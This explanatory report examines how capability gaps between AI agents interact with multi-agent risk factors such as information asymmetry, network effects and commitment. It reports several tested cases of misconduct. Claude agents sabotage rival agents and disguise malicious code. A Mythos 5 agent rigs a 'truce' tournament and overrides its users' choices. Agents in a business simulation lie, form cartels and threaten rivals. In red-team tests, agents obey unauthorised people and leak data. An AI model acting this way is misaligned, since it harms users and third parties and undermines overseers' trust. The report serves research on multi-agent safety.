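In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of what agents do when their users want incompatible things. It ran 120 episodes per model. In each, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same piece of Python software. Each copy was told to use a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew at first that the others existed. In the grid, the goals were mixed, because only one user could get the language they wanted, but endless overwriting would leave all three without a stable result.

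All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and started sabotaging those agents. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic classified an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution.

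Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. The more capable models therefore settled more often, but the truce rate overstates how peaceful they were, because Anthropic also counted some Mythos episodes in which one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this. Its researchers concluded that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force more quickly.

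Some of the truces were also less fair than they looked. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament to compare how well the software performed in each language. In one of them, the agent working in Rust had reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win. It described the proposal to itself as self-serving but principled, and noted that it should avoid being seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the contest, lost, and gave up on what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents settled a question that belonged to their users.

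The tournament ended the conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it. Once the software was in Rust, neither of the other users could get their language without the Rust user losing out, so the outcome was on the Pareto frontier. As with the 95/5 split, the objection is to who lost and how. But the winning agent was no more capable than the other two, because all three ran on the same model. It won because its assigned language was likely to do well on the test it proposed, so its advantage came from its position.

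The percentages don't indicate how often such fights would happen in practice because, as the commentary points out, the researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrator access. The models differ in training as well as capability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability level. It also can't show the effect of a capability gap between agents, because every episode used copies of a single model. A Mythos 5 agent facing two Opus 4.6 agents might propose a truce that they ignore, or it might lock them out before they realise they have a rival.

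## How a gap in capability differs from a gap in information

Information asymmetry is the closest of Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors to a gap in capability. In both cases one agent does worse because another is better equipped, and some risk frameworks merge the two. But either gap can exist without the other, and closing one may not narrow the other.

### Private information

Hammond and colleagues define information asymmetry as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to something they do together. Their main example comes from the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market for used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound and the buyer doesn't. The owner of a sound car would gladly say so, but the owner of a bad one would make the same claim, so the buyer can't rely on it. Buyers therefore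 offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the cars left on the market are worse than average.

Information can also be missing on both sides. Suppose the bicycle seller, who would accept anything above $40, thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $50 or $65. Asking $49 guarantees a sale and a gain of $9. Asking $64 brings a gain of $24 half the time, or $12 on average. The seller does better on average by asking $64, but half the time loses a sale that would have benefited both. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can rule out such losses if taking part is voluntary, nobody subsidises the deal, and neither side knows beforehand that a deal is worthwhile.

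The bicycle seller makes no mistake, and Hammond and colleagues conclude that bargaining failures of this kind come from incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not solve them. Information gaps can therefore cause harm among highly capable agents. The missing information may even be about capability, as when uncertainty about an opponent's strength leads to an avoidable conflict. Hammond and colleagues give much less attention to agents that have the information but can't use it.

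### Do larger models deceive better?

Hammond and colleagues link the two gaps in one sentence of their discussion of deception, where they suggest that differences in model size and in the scale of data sets may make it easier for one model to deceive another. For this they cite *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022), a work of economic theory whose mathematical model does not include AI systems or their size.

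In that model, a sender holds several true facts about some quantity, each off by a random error. The sender chooses exactly one fact to pass on to a receiver, who then acts on it. The sender can't lie, but wants the receiver to act a little differently than the receiver would prefer. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a sender with many facts sends one close to the highest or lowest, even though a more representative fact is almost certainly available.

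More facts leave more room for this kind of selection. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 facts is on average about 1.5 above the truth, and the highest of 100 about 2.5 above it. But a rational receiver who knows how the sender chooses will subtract the 2.5 and won't be misled on average. The receiver still loses precision, because extreme facts are a less reliable guide to the truth. For some distributions of errors, the receiver may prefer a poorly informed sender with the same preferences to an expert with different ones.

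The theory therefore supports at most the part of the sentence about data, and even there the sender doesn't shift the receiver's beliefs on average. A receiver that couldn't work out the correction would be off by the full 2.5. Selective honesty might well deceive a less capable model in this way, but this is an extrapolation because Haghtalab and colleagues assume a receiver who reasons perfectly.

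### The equal-data test

One way to tell the two gaps apart is to give the weaker party all the data the stronger one has, meaning what the stronger party has seen, read or heard about the matter but not the conclusions it has drawn. The gap was one of information if the weaker party's disadvantage then disappears, and one of capability if the disadvantage remains and neither side started from a better bargaining position.

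Suppose used cars are worth either $10,000 or $4,000 to a buyer, with equal probability. Owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, while owners of bad ones would accept $3,000. If buyers could tell the cars apart, good ones would sell for between $8,000 and $10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart values a random car at ½ × 10,000 + ½ × 4,000 = $7,000 and offers at most that, so owners of good cars withdraw. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, their offers fall to $4,000 or less. Buyers and sellers together miss out on a gain of $2,000 for each good car that goes unsold.

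Now suppose every seller discloses a complete sensor log, with each temperature, vibration and fault code since the car left the factory. A specialist could tell from the log whether the car is good, but the buyer's agent can't interpret it. The logs of good and bad cars look alike to this agent, so it still offers at most $7,000 and the good cars still leave the market, even though the sellers have hidden nothing.

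| Situation | Does the buyer's agent have the data? | Can it interpret the data? | Do good cars sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep the logs secret | No | Yes | No |
| Sellers disclose the logs | Yes | No | No |
| Sellers disclose the logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row shows a gap in information and the middle row shows a gap in capability, but the market fails in the same way in both.

The buyer's agent doesn't have to become as good as the specialist for some good cars to sell again. Suppose it judges a log correctly with probability q, whether the car is good or bad. A car it judges good is then worth q × $10,000 + (1 − q) × $4,000 on average, which reaches $8,000 when q is two-thirds. Above that accuracy, some good cars sell, though an agent that is right 80% of the time would still miss one good car in five.

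The definition of information asymmetry is broad enough to cover this case, since an agent that can't read the log lacks information about the car. But on that reading nearly every capability gap becomes an information gap, because one could equally describe a better chess player as better informed about which moves win. Regulators who took this approach would also be inclined to require disclosure, which has already failed in this example.

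### Flaws that are infeasible to find

Disclosure can fail even when the buyers are sophisticated banks. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), Arora, Barak and colleagues studied derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on other assets such as mortgages. Economic theory had suggested that derivatives ease Akerlof's problem, because a few bad loans matter little in a large mixed pool.

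In the paper's basic model, a seller holds many classes of loans. Loans in some classes, called "lemons", always default, while loans in the other classes default half the time. Only the seller knows which classes are lemons. The seller builds many derivatives, each from a pool of loans in different classes. Each derivative pays a fixed sum unless defaults in its pool exceed a threshold number.

A seller can abuse this, for example, in a pool of 10,000 loans. Without lemons, about 5,000 of them default, with a standard deviation of 50. If the threshold is 5,150, three standard deviations above the average, the derivative pays about 99.9% of the time. If the seller puts 600 lemons in the pool, the expected number of defaults rises to 600 + ½ × 9,400 = 5,300, and the derivative almost never pays, although only 6% of its loans are lemons. The same lemons would do far less damage if they were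 spread evenly over all the pools, so the seller concentrates them in some of the derivatives, an arrangement that Arora and colleagues call a booby trap.

Every buyer can see which loans are in which derivative. With unlimited computing power, a buyer could check every possible set of lemon classes to see whether it turns up too often in some group of derivatives. But if 20 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are about 10⁴¹ sets to check. If one draws a line from each derivative to each class it depends on, the rigged derivatives and the lemon classes form a cluster with unusually many lines. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can reliably find such a cluster if the seller plants it well. This assumption is unproven, though it was consistent with the best algorithms known at the time.

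If the assumption holds, buyers with realistic computing power can't distinguish a booby-trapped portfolio from an honest one. They have to price every portfolio as if it contained a trap, and honest sellers suffer for it. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who has lemons in 10% of the classes, facing buyers who think the figure could be anything up to 20%. The loss from mistrust, as a share of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons, is:

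- about 6.2% if the seller sells the loans without using derivatives
- about 2.3% with derivatives that buyers can check
- about 8.5% with derivatives that buyers can't check.

Selling nothing would cost 9%. The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows how derivatives can go from easing Akerlof's problem to making it worse than it would be without them.

The equal-data test doesn't fit this case neatly. The seller has withheld only the list of lemon classes. A buyer with that list could count the lemons in each pool, so under the test the disadvantage is one of information. But unlimited computing power would remove most of the disadvantage even without the list. The car buyer needed both the data and the skill to interpret it, whereas either the list or the computing power is enough for the buyer of derivatives.

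The seller also doesn't have to be more capable than the buyers, because a trap is easy to plant and hard for anyone to find. Arora and colleagues therefore show that publishing the full contents of a product may not protect its buyers, but not that a stronger agent gains at the expense of a weaker one.

### When one gap turns into the other

Capability can produce information. Two purchasing agents might read the same public accounts, job advertisements and shipping records, but only one might work out that a supplier is short of cash and will accept a low price. That agent then has information the other lacks. Arora and colleagues mention that economists call learning through computation alone "fact-free learning".

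Under the equal-data test, this is a capability gap because the slower agent already had all the data it needed. Telling that agent about the supplier's finances could close the gap for the current negotiation, but it would reopen with the next set of accounts. An outsider can therefore mistake a lasting capability gap for a series of unrelated information gaps.

Information can also replace capability, as when a weak student gets hold of the exam answers. Arora and colleagues describe an extreme case based on multiplication. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product is much harder. Computer scientists believe that ordinary computers would need an impossibly long time to do this for a 1,000-digit product. A contract could contain such a number and pay out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the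 last digit of one of its factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two others can estimate what the contract is worth, but a leading investment bank can't, even after reading the whole contract.

The seller in this story may be far less capable than the bank, and would lose the advantage as soon as the bank learned the factors. Information about an opponent can also make up for lower capability. In matching pennies, a machine that is given its opponent's identity can win with far fewer states than one that must identify its opponent.

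General knowledge is harder to classify. An agent trained on more of the medical literature than its rival would still know more if the two swapped places. It seems sensible to count such knowledge as capability and to reserve "information" for facts about the particular deal. The "scale of data sets" that Hammond and colleagues mention is still hard to classify, since a large data set can contain both general knowledge and facts about the deal.

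### A bargaining experiment with graded information

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one experiment varied what an agent knew about its opponent. A supplier agent knew its own cost per unit, and a purchaser agent knew the most it could pay. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a price, and the supplier named a price first in each round. The cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit 120 in one set of negotiations, and they were 70 and 150 in the other, so the gain to divide was always 80.

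Huang and colleagues gave the supplier four levels of information:

| Level | What the supplier knew besides its own cost |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing more |
| Weak | A vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry |
| Moderate | Confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier |
| High | All of this, plus the most the purchaser could pay |

The supplier's share of the gain was measured as (p − c)/(m − c), where p is the agreed price, c is the supplier's cost and m is the most the purchaser would pay. If c is 40 and m is 120, a price of 80 gives each side half the gain.

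The supplier's share was largest at the high level, reaching 0.56 in one set and 0.68 in the other, or prices of about 85 and 124. According to Huang and colleagues, a supplier that knew the purchaser's limit started higher and conceded less. But more information didn't always help. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. At the moderate level in the second set, the two sides almost never reached a deal, so the better-informed supplier usually earned nothing.

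One possible explanation is that the supplier knew the purchaser was desperate but didn't know how much the purchaser could pay, and so asked for too much, like the bicycle seller who holds out for $64. However, Huang and colleagues don't report a similar collapse in the first set. Chance could also explain much of the pattern, since each condition had only three runs.

The experiment varied only the supplier's knowledge, so any capability gap between the agents should have been the same at all four levels. The agents may still have differed in capability, and the main description of the experiment doesn't say which models played the two sides. The results therefore indicate what effect extra information can have, but not how it compares with the effect of extra capability. Anthropic's office market came closer to varying capability alone, since agents on the stronger and weaker models got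 their information in the same way.

An experiment could separate the two effects by telling the purchaser the supplier's cost and then changing the models on each side. If the purchaser's share of the gain returned to half against an equally capable supplier but rose to only 40% against a stronger one, the 10-percentage-point difference would be due to the capability gap.

Huang and colleagues suggest that purchasers could protect themselves by inferring the lowest price the supplier would accept, or by countering high opening offers more firmly. Both are skills, so a capable enough purchaser might make up for some of the information it lacks.

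### Why the remedies differ

The usual remedies for a gap in information are disclosure and verification. If car sellers can prove how good their cars are, those with the best cars will. Buyers will then assume that any car without proof is worse, which gives sellers of the next-best cars a reason to provide proof too, and so on. Economists call this "unravelling". Hammond and colleagues add that AI agents might be able to reveal private information on the condition that doing so won't leave them worse off. This may be easier for software than for people, because other agents can inspect its code.

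Unravelling works only if buyers understand the proof. The owner of a good car gains nothing by publishing a sensor log that the buyer's agent can't understand. That agent needs help, such as an independent inspector that reads the log and reports whether the car is good. A warranty can also help, because the buyer only has to notice that the car has broken down. Arora and colleagues found no direct equivalent for the derivatives they studied, since an honest seller has no simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no booby trap.

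Another option is to make the contracts simpler or harder to manipulate. The derivatives in the example above pay either everything or nothing, so pushing defaults just past the threshold wipes out the whole payment. Arora and colleagues also analysed derivatives whose payments fall gradually as defaults rise. They estimate that this design reduces the extra cost of undetectable traps by a factor of roughly the square root of the pool size, or about 100 for a pool of 10,000 loans. They also propose payment formulas that a seller could distort only by using so many lemons that buyers' algorithms might find the cluster.

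When the stronger agent's advantage lies in how it negotiates, a marketplace can limit that agent's tactics, for example by banning offers that expire within seconds or capping the number of proposals an agent can make. Such rules probably have to be built into the marketplace, because Huang and colleagues found in their experiments that instructing agents to behave fairly was often not enough when they could still gain from exploitation.

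Disclosure could even make a capability gap more harmful. If a marketplace published every agent's past offers, a strong agent could study them to predict a weak agent's next concession, while the weak agent might learn little from the same records. The marketplace might protect weaker agents better by keeping past offers private and requiring sellers to disclose only facts about the goods.

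## Capability gaps in the other six risk factors

Hammond and colleagues' other six risk factors are network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. A capability gap can affect each of them, but a wider gap doesn't always increase the risk. Here, a wider gap means that the stronger agent improves and the weaker one gets worse by the same amount, while everyone's goals, information and positions stay the same.

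### Network effects

A network effect results from how agents are connected rather than from what any one of them does alone. In one experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, answering ten factual questions about the original after each rewrite. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The same model did all the rewriting, so errors can build up without a capability gap. A gap affects where errors enter a network and how far they spread.

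Agents that choose their own partners tend to choose capable ones. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) mixed stronger and weaker models from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The agents exchanged messages while answering questions or debating, and each recipient decided how much more to communicate with the sender. The stronger models usually became more influential, meaning they sent more communication relative to what they received. Some of this concentration of influence came from the experiment's design, which gave more chances to connect to whichever type of agent was already prominent.

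An agent's influence could depend more on its assigned role than on its capability. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy told some agents to explain answers and others to verify them, explainers on a weaker Gemini model became more influential than verifiers on a stronger one. An organisation could therefore put a weak model at the centre of its network just by giving it the role that involves the most communication.

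Errors spread much further from a central agent than from a peripheral one. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced a false claim into two systems in which a manager agent coordinates several workers. The claim reached every agent when it started with the manager, but only 10–16% of agents when it started with a worker.

A weak agent's job also affects how much damage it does. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, simulated a software team with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The team finished its project when all five ran on a strong model. With a weak engineer, the team kept producing code but failed. A weak tester did less harm and saved some effort, because it sent fewer corrections back to the engineer.

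When Xu and colleagues replaced several members, the combined effect was close to the product of the separate effects. For example, if two weak members each cut the completion rate to 80% of its normal level, together they would cut it to about 64%. One simulated team is limited evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that improving only the weakest member may not be enough.

A careful agent can also stop an error that a careless one let through. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these measurements along the paths that messages take to predict how susceptible whole systems would be. In the simplest case, if one agent passes on half of an error and the next passes on a fifth of what it receives, a tenth of the error reaches the end. The predictions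 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that skipped the agent-by-agent step. Giving extra evidence to the agents that the method singled out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and increased the amount of text the systems processed by 16%.

As the capability gap widens, more of the network will probably depend on the strong agent. It makes fewer mistakes, but each one can affect more of the other agents. The weak agent makes more mistakes, which matter most if it has a central role or nobody checks its work.

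### Selection pressures

Training and the choices of the people who develop, buy and discard AI agents make some behaviours more common among those agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that judging agents by how they perform relative to one another may favour aggression and deception, because one agent then gains when another loses.

Suppose a trading agent can make an honest deal in which it earns 60 and its counterpart earns 50, or trick the counterpart into a deal in which it earns 55 and the counterpart earns 10. The honest deal is better for an agent rewarded for its own earnings, but the trick is better for one rewarded for its lead over the counterpart, because it puts the agent 45 ahead instead of 10. Over many rounds of training, rewarding the lead would favour agents that trick others, even though each trick earns them 5 less than an honest deal.

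The agent can choose the trick only if it is capable enough to fool its counterpart. With a wider capability gap, the trick might earn it 70, and even an agent rewarded only for its own earnings would then do better by cheating. Rewarding absolute rather than relative performance therefore offers less protection as the gap grows.

Selection can also change behaviour when there is little or no capability gap between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of similarly capable Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a cooperation game over several generations, with each generation passing its successful strategies to the next. Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and fell. Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

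Training an agent to resist exploitation can make it more likely to exploit others. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives an example from a simulation in which AI models run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of a later model's training.

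When agents learn by competing, each improvement by one gives the other a new problem to solve. Researchers call this an autocurriculum. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, the hiders learned, without being programmed to, to wall themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over using ramps, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach beforehand, again without either tactic being programmed. Hammond and colleagues worry that agents interacting in the real world could similarly push one another towards capabilities that nobody intended.

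This process probably works best when the agents are fairly evenly matched. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, learned partly by playing against itself, so it usually had an opponent near its own level. If the gap is very wide, the weaker agent loses whatever it tries and can't tell which changes help, while the stronger one wins without improving. A wider gap could therefore slow the arms race while making exploitation more profitable. The race could start again if the weaker agent's owner replaced it with a better one.

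### Destabilising dynamics

Agents that react to one another can enter feedback loops, where each reaction provokes a larger one. Differences in speed can make these loops harder to stop.

The standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to the official investigation, a large investor had started a program to sell futures (contracts that track the stock market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the futures and then rapidly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though real demand had not increased. The price of the futures stopped falling only after an automatic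 safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

Two capability gaps contributed to the crash. The selling program couldn't detect that the extra volume was mostly the same futures changing hands, while the algorithms it was selling to could react to every price movement. The algorithms also acted much faster than the people supervising them. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to later research, high-frequency trading contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances but didn't cause it.

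Instability doesn't require a difference in speed, however. In one of its multi-agent tests, Anthropic asked equally fast agents to manage jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they all adopted the same bad strategy of setting up programs that sent requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

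A difference in how fast agents adapt might sometimes stabilize their interaction. Two agents that adapt at the same pace can keep cycling through the same strategies, as when both players in matching pennies keep switching to whatever would have won the previous round. If one adapts much faster, it can settle on a response before the other changes again.

But a wider speed gap leaves less time to step in when something does go wrong. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to react, an agent that makes 100 trades a second will have made 1,000 by then, and one that makes 1,000 a second will have made 10,000. Automatic pauses like the one in 2010 help because they slow the faster party, so the slower one doesn't have to catch up.

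### Commitment and trust

Like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, a commitment binds an agent to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or costly. Suppose two delivery companies use agents to bid for a large contract and a small one. If both agents bid for the same contract, a price war wipes out the profit:

| | B bids for the large contract | B bids for the small contract |
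|---|---|---|
| **A bids for the large contract** | 0 each | A gets 3, B gets 1 |
| **A bids for the small contract** | A gets 1, B gets 3 | 0 each |

If A commits to the large contract first and can prove it, B's best response is to take the small one and get 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call A the Stackelberg leader. A gets 3 even if B is better at forecasting, pricing and everything else, so the capability gap that matters here is in how quickly and convincingly an agent can commit.

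If A and B are equally quick, both may commit to the large contract and get nothing. A clear gap in speed avoids this clash, but the faster agent takes most of the gain. As with the 95/5 split, this unequal outcome doesn't count as conflict.

Hammond and colleagues point out that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully, but that others can exploit an inflexible commitment to cooperate. In the fishing example, if A commits to holding back no matter what B does, B's best response is to overfish, which gives B 4 and A nothing. Hammond and colleagues also mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose unlimited shrimp offer some have blamed for its bankruptcy. The chain was committed to its price, while customers could adapt by eating more.

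A more capable agent could protect itself with a conditional commitment, such as holding back only if B does. B would then get 3 for holding back and 1 for overfishing, so it would hold back. This works only if A can monitor B's catch and B understands and believes the condition. Rigidity helps an agent when the other agent's best response is to give way, as in the contract example, and hurts it when the best response is to take advantage.

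Trust also depends on capability, because an agent can break a promise through incompetence as well as bad faith. Agents differ, too, in how well they judge whom to trust. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. No one warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. The lies were scripted, and a capable liar that adapted to its listener might well do more damage.

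A wider gap should therefore mean fewer clashes between rival commitments, more lopsided results, and weaker agents that are easier to deceive. It could also make the weaker agent reluctant to make any deal, if it knows it can't check what the stronger agent tells it.

### Emergent agency

Emergent agency introduces a different kind of capability gap, between a collective and an individual. A group of AI agents might have abilities or goals that its members lack, just as a termite colony can build a mound that a single termite may be unable to build. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is speculative for advanced AI, and it is the only one of their risk factors without a case study.

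A team of AI models can be less capable than its best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss difficult test questions for four rounds and then vote. They measured each team's shortfall as a percentage of its best member's score, so a team that scores 60 when its best member scores 80 has a shortfall of 25%. Across five sets of questions, the shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%.

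Pappu and colleagues found that telling the teams who the expert was helped only a little. The main problem was that the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams did worse. Compromising also made the teams more robust, since a member instructed to sabotage the work did little damage.

If a team performs at roughly the average level of its members, a wider gap between them wastes more of the expert's ability. For example, a team with one expert who scores 90 and three others who score 50 averages 60, which is 30 points below the expert. If the expert improves to 96 and the others fall to 48, the average is still 60, but the team is now 36 points below the expert.

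The type of task matters too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) summarises earlier findings that teams of agents tend to do well on work that splits into separate parts, and can do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the others. Searching software for security flaws splits easily. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects and share what they learned on a forum, they found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the coordinated group processed about four times as much text and could choose where to search. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from more computing power and the freedom to choose where to search, though its members also built tools and specialised.

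A large group can be much more capable than any individual it deals with, even without becoming more efficient. Anderson reviews three security incidents involving groups of agents that ran on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. In one, agents that were supposed to work separately began sharing their findings, which may have let them succeed where they would have failed alone. Anderson concludes that safety properties often don't carry over from individuals to groups. For example, each agent might accept correction from its operators while the group resists it.

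This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how groups normally behave, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off some monitoring during the tests that led to that incident and was using models that refused fewer security-related requests. Anderson also notes that AI companies have published few tests of what groups of their agents can do. If developers test only individual agents, they could miss the capability gap between a group and the people or agents it meets.

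### Multi-agent security

Multi-agent security concerns attacks that become possible, or harder to stop, when many agents interact. Attackers and defenders rarely have the same skill. A wider gap makes attacks more likely to succeed if the attacker is more skilled, and less likely if the defender is.

The number of agents and how they are combined matter as well as their skill. Hammond and colleagues point out that many simple programs acting together can overwhelm a well-resourced service that could easily handle any one of them. Combining a strong model with a weak one can also produce harm that neither would produce alone.

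*Agents of Chaos* shows that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well an agent resists manipulation. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make them misbehave over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which the team chose for their strong performance at coding and other agent tasks. Even so, some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and disclosed sensitive information, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The team did not follow the agent software's security advice, and designed the study to find weaknesses rather than to estimate how common they are.

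Unsafe practices that spread between agents are a particular problem when the agents are unequal. An attacker can start with the least protected agent, and others may trust the messages it sends. If the strongest agents improve while the weakest get worse, the average can stay the same, but the network becomes easier to enter. The owner of a well-defended agent therefore has a reason to care about the security of the agents it deals with, especially those with access to shared files or accounts.

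The table shows where a capability gap enters each of the six factors and what would probably happen if the gap widened while everything else stayed the same.

| Risk factor | Where a capability gap enters | Likely effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Network effects** | Capable agents attract connections, and weak agents introduce errors | More dependence on strong agents, and more errors from weak ones, especially harmful if those agents are central |
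| **Selection pressures** | A stronger agent is able to exploit others, and training may reward it for doing so | Exploitation pays under more kinds of reward, but mutual adaptation may stall |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Fast agents act many times before slow ones can respond | Less time to intervene, though some cycles may settle down |
| **Commitment and trust** | Some agents commit sooner, more convincingly or more flexibly, and some are better at spotting lies | Fewer clashes between commitments, more lopsided results, and easier deception of weak agents |
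| **Emergent agency** | A group can be more or less capable than its best member | Individuals are at a greater disadvantage against capable groups, and teams that compromise waste more of their best member's ability |
| **Multi-agent security** | Attackers and defenders differ in skill | More successful attacks if attackers are ahead and fewer if defenders are, with the weakest agent an easier way in |

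## Where other risk frameworks place capability gaps

Other researchers use different categories from Hammond and colleagues, so a capability gap might have a clearer place in another framework. Useful points of comparison are what each framework classifies, where differences in ability between agents appear in it, and what it leaves out.

### Earlier frameworks

David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which predates agents built on language models, describes five ways in which interacting systems can fail, starting from examples of poker-playing programs. Several involve one party exploiting how another learns or decides, for instance by controlling what data it sees. Manheim sorts these cases by how the exploitation works rather than by how much more capable the exploiter is.

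Two later frameworks were mainly about risks to humanity as a whole. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) sorted research problems by how many people and how many AI systems are involved, which doesn't require comparing the systems with one another. They were most concerned with the gap between AI and humanity. They called AI "prepotent" if it would transform the world and humans couldn't stop it even by acting together. Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) sorted society-wide risks by who is responsible for them, asking, for example, whether the developers expected the harm.

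### Five recent frameworks

Five publications from 2025 and 2026 classify multi-agent risks or include them as a category. Reid and colleagues organise the risks by who governs the agents, and Huang and colleagues list 15 ways groups of agents go wrong. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) looked for harms that could affect a large part of society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 safety tests for agents and sorts the risks they cover into ten categories.

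| Framework | What it classifies | Where a capability gap appears | What it leaves out or plays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Failures among agents, by how much governance their owners share | As part of a named risk factor, "information and capability asymmetries" | Dealings between agents and humans, and weak members of one owner's team |
| Darius and colleagues | Emergent harms to large parts of society | In the variety of agents considered, from simple controllers to people and organisations | Losses that stay confined to a few agents |
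| Huang and colleagues | 15 failures of groups of agents | Indirectly, in risks about privileged knowledge, status and access to computing | Any risk defined by unequal ability |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 kinds of AI risk, one of them multi-agent | Mainly under "power centralization", which concerns people and organisations | Gaps between agents, in the definition of multi-agent risks |
| Li and colleagues | Ten kinds of risk that safety tests cover, one of them multi-agent | Nowhere in the multi-agent category | Unequal ability between interacting agents |

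Only Reid and colleagues name capability gaps and explain how one can lead to a failure, so their framework handles them best. In most of the others, parts of the problem appear under headings about information, status or the concentration of power. Someone using one of those frameworks could find all the parts without noticing that they have a common cause.

### A named risk factor

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first tier, one organisation runs every agent. In the second, several organisations have accepted shared rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The tier determines who can act on a risk. A company can reconfigure its own agents, for example, but not a supplier's.

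"Information and capability asymmetries" first appears in the second tier. In the table that introduces it, agents have unequal access to useful information or unequal ability to use it, and only the gap in information grows over repeated dealings, whereas in the glossary either gap can compound. The table's wording fits a buyer's agent that can't interpret a car's sensor log, but it fits less well when one agent is just faster. Because the factor combines both gaps, a company using the framework as a checklist might think it had dealt with the whole factor by arranging disclosure, which addresses only the gap in information.

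The clearest path from a capability gap to a failure appears under "deceptive bargaining strategies". One of these is "policy exploitation", in which an agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it. Reid and colleagues reason that the stronger agent is more able to find and use such a flaw. Suppose a purchasing agent always raises its offer after the third refusal. A capable seller could learn this and refuse three times in every negotiation. The seller never lies, so the case fits awkwardly under a heading about deception.

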